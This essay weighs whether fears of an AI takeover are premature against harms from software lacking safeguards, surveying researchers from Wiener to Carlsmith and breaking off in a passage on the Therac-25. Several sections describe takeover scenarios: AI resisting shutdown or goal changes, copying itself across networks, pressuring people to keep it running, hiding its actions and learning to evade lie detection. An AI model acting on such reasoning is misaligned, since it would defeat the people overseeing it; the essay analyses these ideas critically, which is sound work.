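# Are fears of a computer takeover premature? A comparison with the risk from missing safeguards in software

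## The argument, its terms and who has made it

Since the first computers, people have wondered whether machines might one day take control of human affairs. Many computer scientists answer that it is too soon to fear this, and that the danger worth attention is ordinary software whose programmers left out a check, limit or other safeguard. On this view, a trading program with no cap on its losses is more worrying than a machine smarter than its makers. Several well-known researchers took this position between 2014 and 2017, largely in reply to public warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

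The argument has three premises:

1. Remoteness: a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) is so unlikely, or so far off, that nobody needs to prepare for it yet.
2. Present harm: software without adequate safeguards already injures people and destroys money.
3. Distraction: attention and funds are limited, so worry about a takeover comes at the expense of work on the harm that is already here.

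These claims can be true or false independently, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Someone who accepts remoteness and present harm but rejects distraction has a good reason to fix software but no particular reason to stop others from studying takeovers.

### Terms

A safeguard is a part of a system meant to prevent or limit harm when something else goes wrong. A customer might type 50.00 into a bank's payment form, and the program might read 5000 because an error in its code drops the decimal point. The error is a software fault, or bug, meaning a mistake in a program or its specification (the description of what the program should do) that can make the program behave wrongly.

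Several safeguards could still stop the payment, which will go through if none is in place. An input check could compare the sum with what this customer usually sends and flag it if it is unusual. A limit could block any transfer above 1,000. An interlock, a device or program step that blocks a dangerous action unless stated conditions hold, could hold the money until the customer confirms the amount. The bank could also have used a staged release, sending the new version of the form to a few machines first so that the fault would show up before it reached all of them.

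Here, a takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control, against human wishes, over matters that humans now decide. Loss of control is a much broader term for any case, brief or lasting, in which operators cannot direct or stop an AI system. A takeover is the extreme case. A system that keeps running for ten minutes after a stop command is out of control, but it has not taken over. Some of the researchers who considered a takeover remote still wanted work on brief losses of control.

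Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Most takeover scenarios involve one, though the definition of takeover does not require it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for example to run programs or send messages. An agent can pay a customer's refund, for instance, while a chatbot can only draft a letter promising one.

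### Programs that people wrote and models that learned

People write the steps of a conventional program. A rule such as "refuse any transfer above 1,000" is a line of code that an engineer can read, or add if it is missing.

Developers build a learned model differently. They set up a very large collection of adjustable numbers and a procedure for adjusting them. For each example, the procedure compares the model's output with the desired output and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of data. The developers write this procedure, but not the behaviour it produces. MSDN Magazine (2017), a periodical for programmers, remarked that AI systems no longer merely ran their developers' code.

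Reading characters on a page shows why someone would build software that learns from examples. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the software engineer David Parnas (2017) recalled early attempts in which AI experts taught students to interview human readers about how they told an "8" from a "B", and then to program the answers. The rules consistently failed. People could tell the characters apart but could not explain how they did it. A model that learns from labelled examples needs no such explanation, but Parnas warned that these programs can err because their experience was incomplete or biased, and can fail in unusual situations.

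An engineer cannot add a safeguard to a learned model by editing a line of its code. The engineer can either train the model further or surround it with conventional code that inspects its inputs and blocks some of its outputs. In agents, the learned model usually proposes an action and a conventional program executes it. If that program lacks a check, the omission is the same kind found in older software, but the component proposing the actions is much less predictable.

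### The main statements

A forerunner of the argument dates from 2009. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, had convened a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term effects, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chairs. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the group was sceptical about any large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on shorter-term problems that people could act on. Some panelists still wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely.

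Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, brought the argument to newspaper readers five years later in The Wall Street Journal. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet*, Marcus (2014) granted that Hawking and Musk had a point but put the threat they feared many decades away. He added that people were already giving automated systems a great deal of power and needed to be certain that those systems could handle it. In the key passage, which the news site OODA Loop excerpted, he called the damage that mediocre computer programs can do if nobody checks them the "clear and present danger, if not the greatest long-term danger". His example was the stock-market flash crash, in which minor bugs that are hard to eliminate completely had cost hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes. He asked what would happen once nearly perfect software drove cars as well. Among other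 remedies, he proposed more money for program verification (checking rigorously that a program does what its specification requires) and laws on the use of automated systems in specific risky applications.

Marcus used both "mediocre" and "empowered", but "empowered" matters more to his reasoning. In an interview on the podcast EconTalk, excerpted on the blog Afflictor, he compared two programs. A coding error in a phone game with no internet connection will, at worst, crash the phone. A program with a bug and access to the stock market can lose a couple of hundred million dollars very quickly. The second program can do more damage because it has access to more, even if it is no cleverer than the first.

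Marcus did not offer much comfort about the long run, either. Nelson (2014), in *Maybe it is time to fear the robots*, quoted a line from the Journal article: "we have absolutely no way, so far, of predicting or regulating what comes next."

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and by then president of the AAAI, made a similar case in March 2015. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) reports that, in his view, the biggest risk was that the complex algorithms behind self-driving cars, rescue robots or weapons may not always work. Dietterich wanted engineers to build in safeguards, in the sense defined above, so that systems still function safely when their AI components make errors.

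The fullest statement followed that October in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional body for computing. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, urged computer scientists to concentrate on near-term risks and sorted these into five classes, with bugs at the head of the list:

- Bugs are programming errors in AI software. Some errors in ordinary software have already led to deaths and very large costs, and engineers test autopilot and spacecraft software carefully for that reason. Learned systems add two difficulties: guaranteeing that they behave properly at all, and ensuring good behaviour in situations that nobody foresaw. One proposed safeguard is a monitoring layer that watches the system's actions, compares them with the designer's intentions and intervenes when the two diverge.
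- Cyberattacks threaten AI as they do any software, and AI gives attackers new openings. An adversary could tamper with the data from which a system learns, or with the preferences and trade-offs that its designers encoded.
- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" class takes its name from the tale of the enchanted broom. A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car does 125 miles an hour with pedestrians in the way. The system followed the instruction; the human left out the part that everyone takes for granted.
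- Shared autonomy concerns the moment when control passes between machine and person. Investigators have linked airline accidents to misunderstandings as pilots took over from autopilots, since a pilot who has not been watching closely lacks a detailed picture of the situation.
- Socioeconomic impacts are the effects of automation on jobs, wages and the distribution of wealth.

The list includes risks that don't come from missing safeguards. A cyberattack needs an attacker, and automation can depress wages even when every program works perfectly. The Sorcerer's Apprentice, however, is relevant to both sides of the dispute. Dietterich and Horvitz remarked that many of the dystopian stories about superintelligence are variations on it. Researchers now use the word misalignment for a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. A speeding taxi and a runaway superintelligence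 would both count, though at very different scales.

In this article, Dietterich and Horvitz judged the risks from loss of control to be "very small and far in the future", but said in the same sentence that computer scientists must keep investigating them. Readers who cite the article for its list of bugs tend to leave out this recommendation. Dietterich and Horvitz called for deeper study of superintelligence and of any other pathway to "even temporary losses of control". If that study found significant risk, they wanted safety practices to neutralise or minimise it. They also made the same point about power as Marcus, that an autonomous system with access to financial markets or large weapons systems would not have to be particularly intelligent to be dangerous if it ran without careful oversight or failsafe mechanisms.

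Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet and then Google's "chief internet evangelist", made the comparison most bluntly. At an event at the Italian embassy in April 2016, he said that he worried less about AI and robots than about software and robots. Nextgov's *Vint Cerf* attributes his worry to the combination of a bug in the software and a device that acts on that software autonomously. He joked that he avoided the massage chairs at Google's office because they ran software and would surely fold up with him inside. The headline he feared was "100,000 Refrigerators Attack Bank of America". His underlying complaint was that people neglect to update the software that increasingly runs heating and ventilation, or install updates without making sure that they contain no malware.

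In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued that the danger in AI comes from machines that are "too dumb", not from clever ones. He held that dumb machines endanger individual people rather than humanity as a whole, and that worrying about smart machines distracts from this danger. He based his argument on the AI systems of his day, each of which was expert in one task and helpless outside it. In his view, people who see a system beat everyone at Go conclude that it is clever in general and trust it where it has no competence. A medical program, for example, could recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was never equipped to diagnose. As a safeguard, Bundy wanted systems to detect when they are outside their scope and warn their users, and he wanted designers to have a duty to make those limits known.

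Bundy conceded that dumb machines could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let one launch weapons of mass destruction on its own. He thought the United States had come close with the Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983, a plan to detect Soviet missiles by satellite and destroy them with lasers before they reached orbit. The system would have had only seconds to act, so no human could have approved the decision. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that set off the war the system was meant to prevent. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but a person had been there to stop the response. On Bundy's account, then, whether a dumb machine threatens individuals or humanity depends on what people connect it to.

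### Where these authors disagree

These writers differ widely on how remote a computer takeover is. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) hold that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Dietterich did not go that far, though he considered self-aware machines bent on exterminating humans more science fiction than scientific fact. Bundy explicitly allowed that human-level AI is possible in principle, since he thought nothing in human cognition lies beyond scientific understanding, but he had lived through too many cycles of hype to expect it soon.

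Marcus conceded the most. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon* (2015), he saw no limit in principle ("carbon isn't magical"), and on EconTalk he took it for granted that machines would eventually be smarter than people. But he expected nothing very exciting within ten years and left open whether true AI would take decades or centuries.

If the mathematical argument for impossibility is sound, it will stay sound however good machines become, whereas "not in the next decade" is a forecast that researchers can revise. Selman, the panel's co-chair, noted in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that within about five years of the 2009 meeting a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about the urgency, chiefly because machine perception was starting to work.

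Some of the disagreement is about what "taking over" means. UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quotes Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, as saying of computers that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". He seems to have meant that people already rely on such machines for many decisions. That is not a takeover in the sense used here, because people chose the arrangement and can in principle undo it.

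They also disagree about whether fears of a takeover distract from more immediate risks. Bundy said outright that they do. Parnas complained more narrowly that debates about whether robots will treat people ethically draw attention away from whether a given machine is trustworthy enough to use. Dietterich, by contrast, welcomed the attention that AI risk was getting in 2015 as long overdue, and he was pleased that Musk had given $10 million for research on it. Marcus eventually said explicitly that nobody had to choose between present and future risks. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in March 2023, he argued that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but that this is no reason to stop working on sepsis. He still put unreliable but widely deployed "mediocre AI" at the top of his near-term worries, and still thought that language models had little to do with superintelligence.

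The claim returned to the press in autumn 2026 after two events that Franzen (2026) recounted in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that it and its rival OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (L.A. Times, 2026) and *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (The Korea Times, 2026) blamed recent incidents on human oversight and engineering. *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart—It's That It's Stupid* (Random Lengths News, 2026) repeated Bundy's thesis almost word for word.

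## Arguments over whether it is too soon to fear a machine takeover

People who call fears of a takeover premature may mean that a takeover will probably never happen, that it will probably not happen soon, or that it is too early for anyone to do useful work on the problem. Landgrebe and Smith think a takeover will never happen, whereas Marcus thinks only that it will not happen soon. These claims are easy to confuse. An asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2090 will not hit soon, but it will still hit, and there may already be plenty to do about it.

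### The case for fearing a takeover

In its plainest form the argument has five steps:

1. Machines come to outperform people at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. Some of these machines pursue aims that differ from those their makers intended.
3. Almost any aim gives a machine a reason to keep running and to gather resources.
4. The machines have the access they need to act on that reason, for example to networks, money or factories.
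5. People notice too late, or react too slowly, to stop them.

The classic argument that machines will surpass people comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good expected the "intelligence explosion" that the AAAI panel later doubted. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The same paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that the explosion might lead either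 to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily give a machine that aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. For example, a machine with great skill of this kind could use all of it to count the grains of sand on a beach.

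Bostrom's claim is about which machines are possible, so it does not show that anyone will build one with the wrong goal. Better evidence comes from small experiments in which a program learned something slightly different from what its makers wanted. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) collects several of these in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, although he is a critic of the takeover argument. One program, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

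Bostrom had a further thesis, instrumental convergence, about why a wrong goal might lead to a struggle for control. He argued that machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it is still running tomorrow, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep people from changing its goal and to acquire more computers. The same reasoning works for almost any goal that extends into the future. Bostrom drew a much stronger conclusion in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who has examined that conclusion using decision theory, quotes Bostrom as calling existential catastrophe "the default outcome" of creating a superintelligence.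 An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone survives.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It rests on six premises about the period up to 2070. First, it will become possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what holding power would gain them. Second, there will be strong incentives to build and use these systems. Third, it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth. Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity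 has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assesses each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the probability that all six hold is the product of the six probabilities. If each were 80 percent, the product would be about 26 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be under 2 percent. Sceptics point to the number of premises because many premises can be improbable together even when each looks fairly likely. Carlsmith's own estimate for all six was about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. The product covers only this one route to catastrophe, and other routes would add to the risk.

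He also distinguished a takeover from other technological disasters because a capable system that sought power would actively work against the people trying to contain it. Contamination from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. Safeguards against software faults usually have to cope with chance and human error, whereas a safeguard against a power-seeking system would face an opponent searching for weaknesses in it.

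Thorstad thinks that even if power would be useful to a machine, it doesn't follow that the machine will seize it. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. People who fear a takeover must therefore also show that AI systems would pursue power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity. The tomato and chest programs fall far short of showing this, because they were simple programs with slightly wrong goals, and a slightly wrong goal is very different from near-total indifference to people.

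He also suspects that language models understand instructions too well to make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he called far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because what a model writes when asked about its conduct may not match what it does with tools and a task. Carlsmith had also already warned that a sophisticated system would know which behaviour its testers hoped to see.

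Thorstad's distinction still holds, although his test is weak. Bostrom explained why a machine might seek power, but we need experiments to find out whether real machines do. At the same time, a gap in the argument for a takeover does not make a takeover unlikely.

### Machines do only what people tell them

The oldest argument against fearing a machine takeover is that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected this argument outright in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science in May 1960. His main example was IBM's checkers program. The program kept a record of past games and used it to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, based on how they had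 correlated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

Wiener worried mainly about speed. People may be able to understand any machine eventually, but this does not help them if the machine finishes its task first. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, the operator may have a working switch but not realize until too late that he needs to use it.

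In one of Wiener's more mundane examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. A limit on the stock would have saved him, so the example is as relevant to missing safeguards as it is to machine takeover. Another example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival.

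Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. In the reply, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

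Samuel may well have been right that machines have no will, but Wiener's argument does not require them to have one. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked. A rule can also have many consequences that the person who wrote it does not know about. The theorems of geometry, for example, follow from a handful of axioms, and mathematicians have spent more than two thousand years finding them.

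Samuel's reply is also less convincing now because it relies on his claim that a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Today's models learn methods in training that their developers did not write and often cannot describe.

A version of his argument nevertheless reappeared in autumn 2026 in the L.A. Times column, which held that everything people attribute to an AI system comes down at some level to human activity. The column quoted Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She blamed the humans who had failed to engineer safe testing conditions. She may be right, but deciding who is to blame does not settle whether people can lose control of such systems. If careless engineering is enough to cause a loss of control, there is more reason to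 worry, because careless engineering is common.

If Samuel had been right, a takeover would probably never happen. The other arguments for calling the fear premature are more modest, and most have held up better.

### AI systems are expert at only one thing

Bundy supported his view in 2017 with four famous systems. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Boss had won a contest for self-driving cars, Watson had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players. None could do any of the others' tasks, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo needed a human to move the pieces.

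Bundy concluded from this that intelligence has many dimensions, and that AI can go a very long way along one of them without moving along the rest. Forecasts of superintelligence tend instead to picture intelligence as a ladder, with each animal species on its own rung and AI climbing steadily past them. He also doubted that engineers could make a general machine by joining many narrow ones with a switch that sends each task to the right one, because human thinking constantly integrates its different abilities.

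In a published exchange, Myriam Abramson, a reader in Virginia, disagreed with Bundy about whether four programs can represent a whole field. She argued that the narrow design of four well-known systems did not make smart machines harmless, and pointed to deep learning, which had brought computer vision and speech recognition close to human performance. Bundy replied that she was making the mistake he had described, extrapolating from spectacular success in a narrow area, and that general AI "still looks distant".

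It does not look distant in December 2026. A single model can now write prose, program computers and do mathematics, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Even Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a sceptical essay from this year, grants that the leading models are impressively good at all three. OpenAI says that its systems have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations for moving fluids. According to the L.A. Times, a mathematician using an OpenAI tool on the same problem has questioned this claim and in effect accused the company of plagiarising his team's work. OpenAI denied this, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the team's use of its products had helped improve its models.

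Bundy was right, though, that AI's abilities would be uneven. He predicted that its areas of competence would widen and its areas of "dumbness" would shrink but never disappear, and today's models are still uneven. Random Lengths News describes a con artist who posed as a San Francisco 49ers footballer. He had spread the false claim across the internet, so when people checked it with a search engine, the AI confirmed it. Live Science lists long-term planning, consistent reasoning and reliability in unfamiliar situations among frontier models' remaining weaknesses. A takeover would presumably require a lot of long-term planning, so this is a reason to doubt that one is imminent.

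The narrowness of AI systems is otherwise not very reassuring. Carlsmith's first premise requires only that systems beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power. A machine that excelled at hacking and persuasion could do that without general knowledge, such as who plays for the 49ers. And since Bundy accepted that general AI was possible in principle, narrowness was only an argument that a takeover was unlikely soon, and much of the delay he was counting on has already passed.

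### Self-improvement runs into limits

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. *Technological Singularity*, an essay by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, quotes this forecast, which was wrong. Sceptics think they know why an intelligence explosion has not happened and may never happen.

Dietterich and Horvitz appealed to computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In many planning problems, the work multiplies with every step one looks ahead. If each extra step takes ten times as much work, a machine a thousand times faster than its predecessor can look only three steps further. If intelligence is like this, a machine that redesigns itself will gain less from each round, and Good's loop will slow to a stop.

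Other critics disputed forecasts based on progress in hardware. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, had encouraged the inventor Ray Kurzweil to predict that machines would overtake people around 2045. The critics replied that adding transistors does not in itself produce intelligence, and that physics will eventually stop transistors from shrinking. Bundy added that progress in AI also needs new algorithms and concepts. Such breakthroughs tend to come irregularly, so nobody can predict their dates by extrapolating a trend.

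These are good arguments against assuming an intelligence explosion, but they are much weaker against the prospect of machines that surpass people, because complexity limits human brains too. People rarely solve hard planning problems exactly. They use shortcuts, and a machine with better shortcuts could outdo them without violating any theorem. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves allowed that self-design might produce significant jumps in ability.

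A takeover also does not require an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith separates several ideas that people often confuse, including fast progress, progress that breaks with past trends, and a single system that improves itself. He holds that serious risk can arise without any of them. He thinks gradual progress helps because it gives people time to see and correct failures in weaker systems. As of December 2026, AI systems do part of the research that improves AI, with mixed results in tests. People are still involved in this process, and nobody knows whether it will speed up or gradually stop. If complexity slows it down, a sudden takeover becomes less likely, but a gradual one may remain just as likely.

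### People can pull the plug

Live Science gives the current form of this objection, which is that AI depends on electricity, cooling, data centres, specialised chips, networks, technicians and long supply chains, all of them scarce and often fragile. In most scenarios, cutting the power or disconnecting the network stops the machine. The essay adds that a true superintelligence might recognise that it depends on people and that destroying its own support system would be self-defeating.

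The dependence is real, and stories about takeovers often ignore it. But as Wiener pointed out, a switch is useful only to someone who knows when to use it. It also works only if the program is still confined to the machines it turns off. Carlsmith compares a laboratory that shuts down a system after noticing that it tried to open a Bitcoin wallet with a case in which a system has already hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. At the extreme, he suggests, people could remove every copy only by shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. Bostrom made the related point that software that can copy itself exactly has no particular reason to protect any one machine.

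People may also be unwilling to switch a system off. A hospital or an army that relies on it will hesitate, and a capable system could use payment, persuasion or threats to get people to keep it running. Live Science names influence over people as the most likely way for advanced AI to gain control. This is hard to reconcile with its confidence that people could switch such a system off, because people under the system's influence will leave it on.

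Carlsmith stressed that AI systems would face difficulties too, because seeking power is much easier than getting and keeping it. Copies of a system need computers to run on, and new factories and laboratories are hard to hide. Defenders will have AI of their own, and a power-seeking system might have to contend with rival systems as well as with people. Carlsmith thought human correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe, though he would not count on it.

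An off switch is flawed as a safeguard because it does nothing until a person decides to use it. An interlock that halts a system unless someone regularly renews its permission to run would not depend on anyone noticing trouble in time. Limits on which computers an agent can reach would make it harder for the agent to copy itself. Both measures are ordinary engineering, but they have to be in place before the trouble starts.

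The objection weakens as people hand over more work to machines. Carlsmith notes that a machine could control automated factories, weapons and power grids far more easily than ones that need human labour. A takeover that technicians oppose is unlikely while they keep the data centres running, but they may not always do that work.

### Extinction would take too many steps

In 2025 researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked whether an AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by three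 routes:

- Nuclear war would not be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the ash would not match that from the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. Some people would survive.
- Disease might be. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought, however, that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.
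- Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But there are industrial gases that trap heat far better than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted that as an objective, gained control of the key physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could then keep operating without human support. Vermeer still thought it plausible that someone could create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally, and wrote that it was "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

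The study seriously challenges casual claims about extinction, but its findings are less relevant to takeover. The team excluded societal collapse and every other catastrophe with survivors, and considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. An AI system that gained lasting control over human affairs would not need to kill everyone, and it could keep relying on human labour. Two of the study's four requirements for extinction therefore would not apply to takeover. The AI would still need to control physical systems and be able to persuade people and conceal its actions, both of which are hard.

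Marcus made a similar demand for detail after Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) did not believe that machines were trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", though he expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. He argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being, and he had never seen anyone do it well. The best attempt he knew was Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he found unconvincing on this point. He thought that people who predict a war between machines and humans seem to know nothing about how wars work.

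A common answer to those who ask exactly how a machine would take over is that a novice can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. The comparison shows that a detailed prediction isn't needed, but people who expect a takeover still have to explain where the machine's power would come from. Chess players start with equal forces, and a grandmaster who started with only a king would lose to almost anyone. The two sides of the takeover debate disagree about how much power a machine would have.

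The L.A. Times column supports its case by citing Vermeer, who calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they all rest on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Carlsmith would partly agree, since he described his own estimate as subjective and highly unstable. But untestable assumptions don't justify confidence that extinction will not happen, either.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* was just as scornful of people who trade percentages, yet concluded that Coxon's warning was too alarmist about timing but should not be dismissed. It attributed this view to Marcus, perhaps a little generously, since he had called only Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible.

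The science writer Philip Ball objected to the framing of the debate more than to the numbers. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) argued that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists have assumed the people who build the technology must know best. This is a useful warning about authority, because someone can be excellent at training models and know very little about epidemics or the collapse of states. It is weaker as an argument against fearing a takeover, because Wiener and Good raised that worry before the industry existed and had no AI products to sell.

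Few of these sceptics are relaxed about AI in general. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and considers both self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient. His view that unreliable systems do damage now, and that a takeover will come later if at all, has barely changed since 2014.

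### Whether a distant date makes the fear premature

The sceptics may be right about timing. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked colleagues when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that experts can expect superintelligent AI to be more than 25 years away and still consider it a threat. Russell had given that answer in the survey, and he did consider AI a threat. They said the same results could have run under the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Etzioni had treated "not soon" as "not ever", and by that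 reasoning, they added, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The argument in Bostrom's book explicitly did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

Dafoe and Russell also gave an example of a confident dismissal. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his time, described the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Good's missed deadline is a fair answer to this example, and a policy on AI safety should not depend on either kind of forecast. In his response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an insult to Bostrom, maintained that claims about the risk should rest on data, and wrote that time would tell on the rest.

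A distant date for a takeover does matter if it makes work done now useless. The arguments about narrow AI, the limits of self-improvement and the off switch don't show that it does, because they concern only whether or when a takeover might happen. In the 2010s, some sceptics argued that scientists understood climate change and gene editing well enough to estimate the dangers and design a response, but that nobody understood superintelligence well enough to do either. They had a point, since an engineer who tried in 1960 to design detailed safeguards for today's models would have wasted the effort. But Wiener's general advice from that year, to make quite sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one people really want, is still good.

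As of December 2026, this is the hardest version of "premature" to defend, because researchers can now look for unintended aims in existing models and test remedies on them. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for cases in which relatively weak systems deceive people or break out of containment. He would rather have these cases early, while people can still control the systems and have time to learn from them. Not all the lessons may carry over to stronger systems. He cautions that if developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect.

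When to start safety work depends on how far away the danger is and how long the work will take. Some of the work is also worth doing even if one doesn't believe in a takeover. Vermeer thinks extinction would be immensely difficult to cause, but still supports investment in AI safety research because the same practices reduce smaller, more certain harms. The out-of-scope warning that Bundy wanted for medical programs would be just as useful in an agent with access to a power grid.

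## Accidents caused by missing safeguards in ordinary software

The argument's second premise, that missing safeguards already cause harm, is about past events, so it is easier to check than a forecast about superintelligence. Regulators and legislators investigated several of the accidents below. Some of the other accounts come from the companies involved, which describe the engineering in detail but are probably less frank about the management.

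Blaming an accident on a missing safeguard means claiming that a software fault did harm and that a check, limit or interlock would have prevented or reduced that harm. The first claim is rarely in doubt, but the second is harder to prove because nobody can rerun the accident with the safeguard in place. The best evidence would be a case, such as one from radiation therapy, in which two machines had the same fault but only one had the safeguard.

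### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer in two ways. For shallow tumours, it fired a beam of electrons at the patient. For deeper ones, it fired the beam at a target to produce X-rays. The X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much beam current, and a turntable first had to move the target and a filter into the beam's path. A program set the beam and the turntable to suit the mode the operator typed in.

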